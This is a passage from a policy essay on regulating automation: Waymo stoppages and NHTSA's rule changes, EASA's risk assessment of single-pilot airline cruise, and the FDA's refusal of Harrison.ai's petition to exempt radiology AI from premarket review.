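Crash counts leave out some of the harm a driverless car can cause, such as a patient's death after a stopped car delays an ambulance. When a blackout in San Francisco left traffic signals dark, some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Representative Lori Trahan cited the episode when she called for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews.

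Stoppages are also more likely than ordinary driving mistakes to happen all at once. When traffic lights lose power, human drivers react in different ways and most get through the intersection, but cars with the same software may all stop for the same reason. Similarly, banks with similar risk models may all sell in the same week. An average rate per million miles doesn't show whether stoppages happen together, which matters because a city can cope with a hundred stalled cars spread over a year much more easily than with a hundred in one evening.

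When a driverless car stalls, a firefighter may be able to get in and drive it out of the way if it has manual controls. A car without them has to be moved by software, remote staff or a tow truck. Design standards do not require pedals for this purpose, and a company could meet the need in another way, but a comparison of stopping distances would not reveal that need.

Some dangerous mistakes cause no crash at first. Suppose several driverless cars drove onto a stretch of freeway closed for construction and hit nobody. Waymo's safety data would not show the problem, because they cover only crashes on city streets. But a car that did this at freeway speed could kill a worker, and it would be foolish to wait for enough deaths to calculate a rate.

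A state that controls where driverless cars can operate could ban them from its freeways without restricting the rest of the service. A federal law that overrode state rules could remove this option unless NHTSA had equivalent powers and used them as quickly.

### The cost of waiting

Too much caution can also lead to deaths. RAND modeled the choice between releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. It found that releasing them earlier could prevent more harm, and Waymo cites this finding.

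An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some region, and driverless cars could take over half of the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 50 lives a year. Cars that are 80 percent safer would save 400, but they will not be ready for ten years. The lives saved over 20 years would be:

| Policy | First ten years | Next ten years | Total |
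|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the safer cars | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Release now, and the cars improve on schedule | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Release now, and the cars never improve | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Waiting leads to 500 more deaths if the cars improve on schedule, but saves 3,000 lives if early release locks in a mediocre design. RAND's argument is more plausible in general, because companies learn from driving and can update software in cars they have already sold. But it holds only if someone establishes that the first cars are safer than human drivers and makes sure they keep improving. It therefore supports early trials with thorough crash reporting, not less reporting.

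Getting driverless cars onto the road does not always require relaxing a design standard. Waymo drove its 271 million miles in cars with pedals. A rule requiring brake pedals increases road deaths only to the extent that it keeps safe cars off the road or makes them so expensive that fewer people use them. The rule was a barrier for Zoox, which designed its car without manual controls. Whether it led to any deaths depends on whether Zoox's passengers would otherwise have ridden with Waymo or with a human driver.

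### Brake pedals now, driving tests later

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to remove the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in cars that people will never drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as any other. Covington quotes the agency's statement that whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation is "an independent question" about the driving software. The proposal is a sound change to an outdated rule, because brake controls that nobody will use do not help a car stop. It would be reasonable even if driverless cars had no better crash record than human drivers.

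NHTSA has proposed similar changes for windshield wipers, defrosters and gear displays, and plans more. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that once the agency has finished these changes, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". That would spare manufacturers a slow application, but it would end the cap on the number of cars and the operational terms that come with an exemption. A company could deploy any number of cars without first showing NHTSA how well they drive.

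In March 2026 NHTSA began work to fill this gap with the first federal performance requirements for driving software. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes these as rules for how the cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. The work is difficult because federal law requires such standards to be objective. It is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car responds sensibly to a police officer waving it away from a closed road than to measure a stopping distance.

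In June the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that requires manufacturers to submit a safety case and monitor their cars after release. The regulation will not apply in the US unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. A House committee has approved a bill that would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to show that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. NHTSA says it cannot ask a robotaxi company that wants an exemption to show the same for its cars.

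NHTSA may change its equipment rules before it has a driving test, because removing a pedal requirement is much simpler than writing a test, and the consortium's three years run until 2029, a year after Zoox's exemption expires. In that case, the main federal checks on how the cars drive would be crash reports, investigations and recalls, all of which come after the cars are on the road. NHTSA could strengthen those checks by requiring every company to report its mileage along with its crashes. The public could then calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla, as it can now do only for Waymo.

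## Cockpit automation and the proposal to fly with one pilot

Unlike a driverless taxi, which can usually stop within seconds if something goes wrong, an airliner over the Atlantic can be hours from a runway. European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during the cruise, arguing that cockpit automation already lets a single pilot manage safely. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

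### What the manufacturers propose

EASA distinguishes two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests, and both are on duty for take-off and landing. Long flights now often carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and eMCO would let airlines carry fewer. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), which might follow, one pilot flies the whole way.

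Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe the manufacturers' case that existing automation, together with new procedures and training, makes long periods with one pilot possible. An autopilot can hold course and altitude for hours, and modern aircraft guide pilots through the checklist when something fails. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a project leaflet, reports that the main European manufacturers are confident they can meet the safety objective and are preparing their own safety cases.

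They can also point out that pilots who become unexpectedly tired may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. Hilditch (2020) found such naps on 46 percent of 239 flights at a long-haul airline. But the version of eMCO the researchers tested would leave one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, more than three times as long, and would make this a routine part of the flight.

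Most of this is conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance. AI could play a larger part in future cockpits, for example by checking camera images for signs that a pilot is falling asleep, or by recommending an airport for an emergency landing. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne, where EASA has its headquarters.

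### Equivalent level of safety

Aviation regulators often let a manufacturer deviate from the exact terms of a requirement if other design features make up for it. EASA (2020) lists such "Equivalent Safety Findings" for the Airbus A350. EASA's rulemaking task on eMCO applies the same test to the crew, requiring that flying with one pilot be at least as safe as today's flights with two. The new equipment and procedures would therefore have to compensate for everything the second pilot does.

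To judge in advance whether airliners would be as safe with one pilot, analysts have to go through the hazards one by one and ask what would replace the second pilot in each. Accident counts cannot answer the question beforehand. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in five million flights. By the rule of three, airliners with one pilot would have to make 15 million flights without a fatal accident before analysts could say, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatal accident rate was no higher.

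EASA's test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the pilot, so a lack of evidence counts against them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once took the opposite approach to some Cessna business jets that normally need two pilots. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency first let one pilot fly them in 1984, and answered safety concerns by noting that no data "specifically showed a degradation of safety". It also expected the exemption to save operators money and produce useful data. In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would end these exemptions because of safety concerns and widespread non-compliance with their conditions.

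EASA compares a future cockpit with one pilot to today's cockpit with two, rather than to the future cockpit with two. This baseline is more generous to the manufacturers, because the proposal could pass even if keeping the second pilot would be safer still. It is the right baseline only if airlines would not buy the new equipment without the savings on pilots.

### The risk assessment

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, with the German Aerospace Center and other partners. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed companies, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then worked through about two dozen situations, such as an engine failure or a thunderstorm ahead, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

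A sudden loss of cabin pressure shows how the method works. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. Rutten and colleagues assumed that a suitable aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself. The pilot at the controls can put on a mask at once, but the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put one on within perhaps 15 seconds. The researchers could not say whether this is feasible.

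The study identified five main areas of concern:

| Concern | Both pilots on duty | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | A colleague usually notices quickly | No single device detects every kind |
| Fatigue | Each can keep the other alert | The pilot flying may doze off unseen |
| Grogginess after waking | Both can act at once | The sleeper may need up to 35 minutes to recover |
| Cross-checks | Each checks the other's work | The pilot flying has to check his or her own |
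| Physiological needs | One can leave the cockpit | Healthy pilots need a toilet about every two hours, but a rest period can last two and a half |

### The two experiments

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator. In one, a passenger fell seriously ill while the weather closed a nearby airport. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain waited outside the simulator until the pilot flying called for help. For the first 15 minutes after returning, the captain could only observe and be briefed, to allow for the grogginess of someone who had just woken up.

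The automation performed well. All nine lone pilots carried out the failure checklists correctly, and several participants said the same failures would have been much harder to manage in an older Airbus. But the median mental workload rating during the hydraulic failures was 7.9 out of 10, and two pilots gave the maximum rating.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews changed it once the captain was back on duty. In 11 runs the captain began helping earlier than the 15-minute rule allowed, and several pilots called a fixed waiting time artificial. A safety case that relied on captains to sit and watch during an emergency would therefore be unrealistic.

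The second experiment tested real sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, report that five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning after sleeping less than four hours on average. The first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. For two crews, the rest period lasted the full two and a half hours. For the other three, the researchers interrupted it after 67 minutes by announcing that the destination airport had closed, then simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

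The interrupted crews were about as fast at the urgent steps as the crews whose first officers had been awake for an hour, although their own first officers had woken only about four minutes before the fire. They released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 for the other crews. This result favors the manufacturers. However, one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. The researchers also note that grogginess affects accuracy more than speed, and that waking from deep sleep at night would probably make the grogginess worse.

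### What a second pilot catches

An aircraft can check for mistakes that its designers anticipated. In the A350 experiment, one pilot flying alone accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure. An alarm sounded, and he switched it back on.

Other mistakes produce data that a computer accepts as normal. A pilot might repeat a controller's instruction correctly and then enter the wrong heading, which the autopilot would follow because it is valid. False GPS signals can produce a wrong but plausible position. A second pilot who heard the instruction, or who expected to see a different coastline, could notice that something was wrong without anyone having programmed a check for it.

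Sometimes a colleague helps just by listening. Another lone pilot in the A350 experiment chose to divert to Lisbon without taking in a notice about a closure there. He caught the mistake himself when he explained his decision to the captain.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a colleague's check can help. Suppose a pilot makes a serious mistake on one flight in 100 and a colleague misses one in ten of these mistakes. A mistake then goes uncorrected on one flight in 1,000. If pilots instead check their own work and miss half of their mistakes, that rises to one flight in 200. Self-checking is weaker because whatever caused the mistake, such as a misheard word, is likely to spoil the check too. To replace the colleague, software would have to catch nine mistakes in ten, including kinds that nobody had foreseen. Track inspectors and radiologists can provide a similar check on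 machines.

Two pilots can also share a mistake, particularly if a junior one is reluctant to contradict the captain. The second pilot then adds less safety than this calculation suggests.

A second pilot's value is clearest when the other pilot collapses. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American records from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures are better evidence about flying alone throughout than about eMCO, in which a second pilot is at least on board, and they predate modern automation.

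Partial incapacitation is more common and harder to detect. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 2.5-hour rest periods. The estimate is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include extreme tiredness.

In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be at least seven and a half minutes. Many cargo flights have no flight attendants. Eye-tracking cameras can help detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may keep them from working. Sensors that measure heart or brain activity could reveal more, but the researchers expect pilots to reject them as intrusive.

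### Attention when the automation rarely fails

When automation works almost all the time, the pilot has little to do but watch it. After hundreds of uneventful hours, the pilot tends to check the instruments less often and less carefully, and also gets less practice at flying by hand. If the automation then fails, a pilot who may have been drowsy a minute earlier has to understand the problem quickly and fly the plane skillfully. More reliable automation makes such failures rarer but can leave the pilot less ready for them.

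The A320 experiment offers some evidence of this loss of alertness. The two captains who flew the full rest period alone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. Their average rose from 5 at the start to 8.5 after an hour and a half, though it varied after that. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue at some point while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One of them suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

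The experiment cannot show how much of the sleepiness came from the automation or from being alone, because the captains had slept very little and could not have coffee or snacks, and there was no comparison group of crews with both pilots on duty. Rutten and colleagues measured how sleepy the captains felt, but not how many warning signs they missed.

A system could require the pilot to press a button every few minutes, as some trains do. A missed press would reveal that the pilot had fallen asleep, but a pilot can press a button without paying much attention to the instruments.

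### Not shown to be as safe

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" when one pilot flies alone in the cruise. It did not conclude that this is more dangerous, and the experiments were too small to show whether it is. If 28 percent of all pilots would get the hydraulic checklists wrong when alone, a group of nine would still all get them right about one time in 20. The researchers knew this beforehand, and *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Rouwhorst, 2024) records one of them warning that the simulator runs could not produce statistically relevant results.

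The manufacturers can fairly reply that the study assessed today's cockpit, not the one they intend to build. Airbus's listed aims for the new design include managing drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break. But Rutten and colleagues repeatedly say they could not assess the planned systems because manufacturers had not provided the details. Companies have reasons to keep unfinished designs secret, but they cannot expect a regulator to count the benefits of equipment it has not been able to examine.

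The study found that existing devices detect a pilot's incapacitation less reliably than a second pilot does, and that nobody has found a full substitute for two pilots checking each other's work. This is evidence that removing the second pilot from today's cockpit would make flying less safe, but it doesn't show by how much.

### What each side stands to gain

Airlines could save on wages, and manufacturers could sell aircraft that are cheaper to operate. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* notes that Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like a single pilot to fly the company's Boeing 737s. In the same article, Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls the push for eMCO "commercially driven" and says new technology must complement the two-pilot crew, not replace it.

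Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, and their allies are open about this. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page of the International Transport Workers' Federation, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cuts to cabin and ground staff would follow. The unions' claims should be checked because of these interests, but the unions did not invent the gaps the study found.

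The savings may depend on relaxing a second rule. The study expected no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and it did not expect them to. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about the effects of such a change. A flight might then be legal only if both pilots got their planned rest, so waking a colleague could mean landing short of the destination. That would give a tired or worried pilot a strong reason not to wake the colleague.

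### Smart cockpits first

EASA now intends to develop and test the new technology with two pilots. In the longer term, it envisages a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and protect against security threats. It will consider smaller crews only if this equipment proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* describes the decision as a pause. The stated aim of the rulemaking task is still to allow eMCO safely, but as of early December 2026 EASA does not appear to have proposed a rule to permit it. Ryan reports that the agency is also moving toward AI requirements for specific areas of aviation, which would not in themselves allow smaller crews.

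Testing with two pilots is a good way to gather the missing evidence. Airlines could record each mistake the second pilot catches and check whether the software would have caught it too. They could also compare how quickly the monitoring system and the second pilot notice that the other pilot is drowsy. Mistakes and drowsiness are far more common than accidents, so useful results could come within years. But a pilot may stay more alert beside a colleague than alone, so EASA would also need larger simulator trials comparing lone pilots with ordinary crews.

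## The petition to exempt radiology AI from review before sale

If someone petitions the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop reviewing a type of moderate-risk medical device before sale, and the agency does not respond within 180 days, US law treats the petition as granted. European aviation regulators, by contrast, treat a lack of evidence as a reason to keep the second pilot. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software helps radiologists read scans, filed a petition covering six categories of product. The FDA refused it on April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline.

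### How the review works

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI-enabled devices are in class II, for moderate risk, and their makers must usually send the agency a premarket notification, called a 510(k). A company cannot sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance in tests. It has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k)s.

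The petition covered software that does three jobs:

- Detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, such as a possible lung nodule.
- Diagnosis software assesses an area that the radiologist has picked out, for example by scoring how likely a lump is to be cancer.
- Triage software alerts staff to urgent scans, such as one that may show bleeding in the brain, so that someone reads them sooner.

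Some products combine detection and diagnosis.

The FDA can exempt a type of class II device if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Its notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025) lists the factors it generally considers, including whether the device has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, and whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe before it harmed anyone. Harrison.ai made arguments about both of these factors.

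### What Harrison.ai asked for

Under the petition, a company with one earlier clearance could have sold further products without a 510(k). Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a triage clearance would have exempted only other triage software, while a clearance for detection or diagnosis would have exempted software for detection, diagnosis or triage. A company with clearance for software that marks lung nodules could therefore have started selling software that scores breast lumps.

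In return, the company would have had to monitor the product's performance after sale, let users export its results, and supply it only to sites that trained their staff to use it. The company would still have had to report adverse events, manage recalls and maintain a quality system. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, estimates that the affected categories make up about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

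The main argument was about access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, Harrison.ai says that radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings, including some on brain scans. The company also cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for a long time, and a program could flag a tumor in the meantime.

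Harrison.ai blames the gap on the evidence the FDA expects, particularly studies in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. These studies are expensive for a product that looks for many findings at once. If a finding appears in one X-ray in 1,000, a company has to search about 100,000 X-rays to collect 100 examples, and it may have to run similar searches for dozens of other findings.

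High costs don't show that the review is unnecessary. To argue that it is, the petition relied on two claims about risk: few adverse events had involved this software, and radiologists readily detect changes that affect its safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing.

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department had already proposed ending 510(k) reviews for a wide range of devices, including AI software. The Biden administration withdrew the plan that April. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that officials found it had been "published without adequate scientific support". The plan had also relied on counts of adverse events, which can be too low because people do not always report them.

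The 180-day deadline gave the new petition a better chance than its evidence alone would have. The FDA took more than two months to publish its notice and then had to allow 60 days for comments, which left about seven weeks to decide. An agency short of staff could allow an exemption by missing the deadline, without ever judging it safe. Some observers also wondered whether the agency would want to refuse. *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* (Aguilar, 2026) pointed to the Trump administration's promises of deregulation and to the new head of the FDA's digital health center, a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

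### Why the FDA refused

The agency's 16-page letter rejected the whole proposal, mainly because clearing one product does not show that a company can make the next one safely. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey quotes the agency as saying that a company with a clearance may not even have experience of the processes used to develop the cleared device. It might, for example, have bought the product from another company. Even an experienced developer needs different data, medical expertise and methods of establishing the right answers for a new disease. The test also depends on what the software does, since detection software has to find the suspicious area, while diagnosis software has to score an area that someone else has found.

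The FDA supported this with its own records. It looked at all the applications it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had first put every one on hold. In each case, the reasons included faults in the company's performance testing of the software or in the results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai concludes the opposite from the same statistic, arguing that a standard nobody meets at the first attempt must be flawed. All of these applications eventually succeeded, so each company did something to satisfy the reviewers, but the statistic doesn't show what. If a company corrected a program that missed too many tumors, the hold protected patients, but if it only rewrote its statistical analysis, the hold mostly delayed the product. The FDA could find out by counting how often a hold led a company to change its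 software or narrow its claims. Harrison.ai itself suggests tracking how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback.

Either way, the statistic weakens Harrison.ai's petition, which depended on the claim that experienced companies need less supervision. All of these companies had received a hold despite their experience.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice if the software's performance declined. A radiologist who disagrees with the software often does not know which is right. After a screening mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell whether a suspicious area is cancer, and nobody does a biopsy when neither the doctor nor the software has flagged anything. If both have missed a tumor, the doctor may not find out for years.

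The small number of adverse events was weak evidence for a similar reason. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the FDA replied that users do not record failures such as false positives as adverse events, and that its own reviews may partly explain the low number. In terms of the four-way comparison, the petition used the record of AI under the review requirement to predict the record of AI without it.

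Finally, the FDA objected to the monitoring plans. Under the petition, each company would have judged the risk of its own product, written a plan to match and decided what to do if something went wrong. The agency would have had no way to evaluate individual plans. The FDA called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, notes that the agency argued both that it could not legally grant the exemption and that it should not.

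This was the petition's most avoidable weakness. Harrison.ai could have proposed that the FDA approve each plan, or that a product lose its exemption if its accuracy fell below a set level. The railroads' waiver for track inspection has a similar condition for returning to the ordinary rules, although it measures only part of the risk.

### Supporters and opponents

Most of the 48 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned that radiology AI can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without obviously malfunctioning. It also pointed out that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones.

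The software company Lunit supported the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket* quotes Lunit's argument that repeating the 510(k) process "for every minor software update or new lesion type" adds little safety for experienced companies. This is plausible for minor updates but much less so for new types of lesion, which may look different and need different test data. Another supporter, Quibim, said the current process pushes companies to seek clearance for one finding at a time, so doctors get a collection of narrow tools. Both companies sell radiology AI and stood to gain from an easier route to market.

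One of their competitors, RevealDx, wanted the FDA to reject the petition entirely, because nobody had established how well monitoring after sale works. RevealDx had just obtained its own clearance, which may have made it less keen for others to skip the process. The Coalition for Health AI, whose nearly 3,000 members include more than 200 health systems, said the existing reviews filter out algorithms that perform badly. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called the proposal "a dangerous gamble with patient lives".

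The American College of Radiology (2026) was less hostile. It listed conditions under which an exemption might work, including audits of a company's quality system and compulsory participation in an independent national registry that compares the software's performance across hospitals. The college runs such a registry. It also gave Harrison.ai some support on the cost of evidence, suggesting that if only people qualified to read scans on their own may use the software, the FDA might rely more on tests of the software alone and less on studies of whether it improves radiologists' performance.

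But its members worried about who would check the products. Large hospitals could test a new product themselves, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer, and nobody pays either group to do this testing. Buyers would also know less, because exempt products would not have the public summaries of 510(k) applications, which are the main source of information about how these products perform.

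### Accuracy at new hospitals

Much of the dispute is about how well software that works in one hospital will work in another, where the scanners, settings and patients differ. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms tested both on data like those used in development and on data from elsewhere. Of these, 70 (81 percent) performed worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for about half of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for about a quarter. These were published algorithms tested on collected scans, not products in daily use, so commercial software that has passed a review may do better.

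Even software that stays equally good at recognizing a disease can become less useful in a new place. In this invented example, a program flags 90 percent of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of those who do not:

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist hospital | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 45 | About 50 |
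| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 15% |

A radiologist at the clinic would soon learn to distrust the alerts and might start ignoring the correct ones too.

Accurate software may also fail to help the people who use it. The National Center for Health Research, a consumer-oriented think tank, points out in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA* (2026) that clinics widely adopted older detection software for mammograms before anyone had shown that it improved patients' health. Lehman and colleagues (2015), whom the center cites, later compared mammograms that radiologists had read with and without such software. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with it and 87.3 percent without it, and they detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. That software was much cruder than today's AI, but its history is a good reason to keep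 studies of how radiologists perform with a product. Harrison.ai would like the FDA to rely less on such studies.

This evidence also poses a problem for defenders of the current system. The FDA had cleared mammogram software of this kind before it proved disappointing. The National Center for Health Research also cites a 2025 study that found many cleared AI devices lack robust testing across hospitals and populations. RSNA says many practices find that AI does not perform as expected on their own patients. A review before sale can check only the evidence available then, so patients also need someone to monitor the software afterward.

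Monitoring has its own limits, as another invented example shows. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients a year whose chest X-rays show lung cancer, and its software flags 90 of them on average. A change of scanner reduces that to 80. If the hospital eventually learned of every cancer, it could treat 84 or fewer flagged cancers in a year as a warning. That rule would catch the decline 87 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 4 percent of the time. But the hospital would need a full year of cases, plus the time it took to learn of the missed cancers. In the first three months it would expect 20 flagged cancers instead of 22 or 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

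Twenty such hospitals that pooled their results would have 100 cases in under three weeks, which is the advantage of the registry that the American College of Radiology proposed. Pooling would quickly reveal a bad software update that affected every hospital, but the average could hide a problem at one of them, just as a railroad's overall defect rate can hide a problem on one line.

Review and monitoring therefore catch different faults. A reviewer can stop a poorly tested program before it reaches patients, while monitoring can detect a decline in performance that begins after installation. The petition offered more monitoring in exchange for less review, but the FDA does not have to reduce review to get more monitoring. RSNA wants vendors and users to report problems directly to the agency while keeping the 510(k) process in place.

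### Approving changes in advance

The FDA told Harrison.ai that companies could achieve many of the petition's aims through a predetermined change control plan. This also relaxes a rule, since a company with an approved plan can make significant changes to its software without a new application for each one. Under a plan, unlike under the proposed exemption, the FDA sees the tests and the pass marks beforehand.

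The agency reissued its December 2024 guidance on these plans in August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025) and the FDA's full guidance text, the process works like this:

1. The company lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It describes how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve.
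3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and can ask for revisions or clear the device without the plan.
5. The company makes a change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it, record what it did and tell users.
6. If the change is not in the plan, or the company has not followed the agreed method, it will probably need a new application.

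Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from portable X-ray machines. The new version must flag at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 6 percent of other patients, on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three attempted changes might turn out as follows:

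| Change | Test result | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on portable X-rays | Flags 94%, wrongly flags 5% | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain again on more of them | Flags 95%, wrongly flags 9% | Keep the previous version or try again |
| Add detection of lung nodules | Not covered by the plan | Apply for a new clearance |

The second version finds more collapsed lungs, so the company might be tempted to release it. The plan prevents this because the company agreed to the limit on false alerts before it saw the result. Under the petition, the company could have chosen its own limit.

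The guidance also protects against a gradual decline in accuracy. When a company applies for its next clearance, it must compare the new product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. If it compared each version only with the one just before it, a series of small losses could each look acceptable.

The FDA therefore had a good answer to Lunit on small updates, but a weaker one to Harrison.ai, which wants to add dozens of findings. The agency recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, and Harrison.ai objects that the FDA would still demand expensive evidence under these plans.

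Few companies have used the plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found approved plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4 percent) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Many of those devices predate the final guidance, so the share may rise. But if it stays this low, the FDA will find it harder to present the plans as a practical alternative. The researchers concluded that unidentified barriers were discouraging companies. RSNA would make the plans compulsory, which would raise the number of plans without removing the barriers.

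### Looser rules for decision-support software

Three months before it refused the petition, the FDA relaxed its approach to other medical software. KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* reports that Commissioner Marty Makary announced lighter oversight of digital health products in a January 2026 speech at a consumer electronics show.

One of the changes concerns decision-support software, which gives doctors recommendations about a patient. Congress had already excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA used to regulate products that gave only a single recommendation, but they can now go on sale without its review if they meet the other criteria, according to a news report quoted by the blog Discoveries in Health Policy. The report adds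 that this appears to allow unreviewed generative AI for some tasks, such as summarizing a radiologist's findings.

The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because a radiologist can compare a summary with the findings it is based on and notice a missing fracture, but nobody can check a cancer score that way without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Congress made a similar distinction when it kept software that analyzes medical images within the definition of a device. Still, the January change depends on busy doctors checking the summaries, and a doctor who has seen 200 correct ones may not read the next one carefully. The change also followed a political promise to deregulate AI and encourage its use, which is a different justification from evidence that the software had lowered risk.

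### Since the refusal

Companies have continued to bring new kinds of radiology AI through the ordinary review process. In September 2026 DeepHealth obtained 510(k) clearance for software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its clearance shows that the process can handle this technology, but not how much time or money the process took.

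In November, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough device designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology*, 2026). The designation offers a company priority review and more contact with FDA staff, but does not allow it to sell the product.

Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after they enter use. Better monitoring could eventually strengthen the case for an exemption, because it would show how often cleared products lose accuracy and how quickly anyone notices. The FDA can exempt a type of device without a petition, and the law requires it to reconsider, at least once every five years, which class II devices still need a 510(k). Harrison.ai or another company could also file a new petition, which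 the FDA would have 180 days to answer.

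## The claim that advanced AI will correct its own faults

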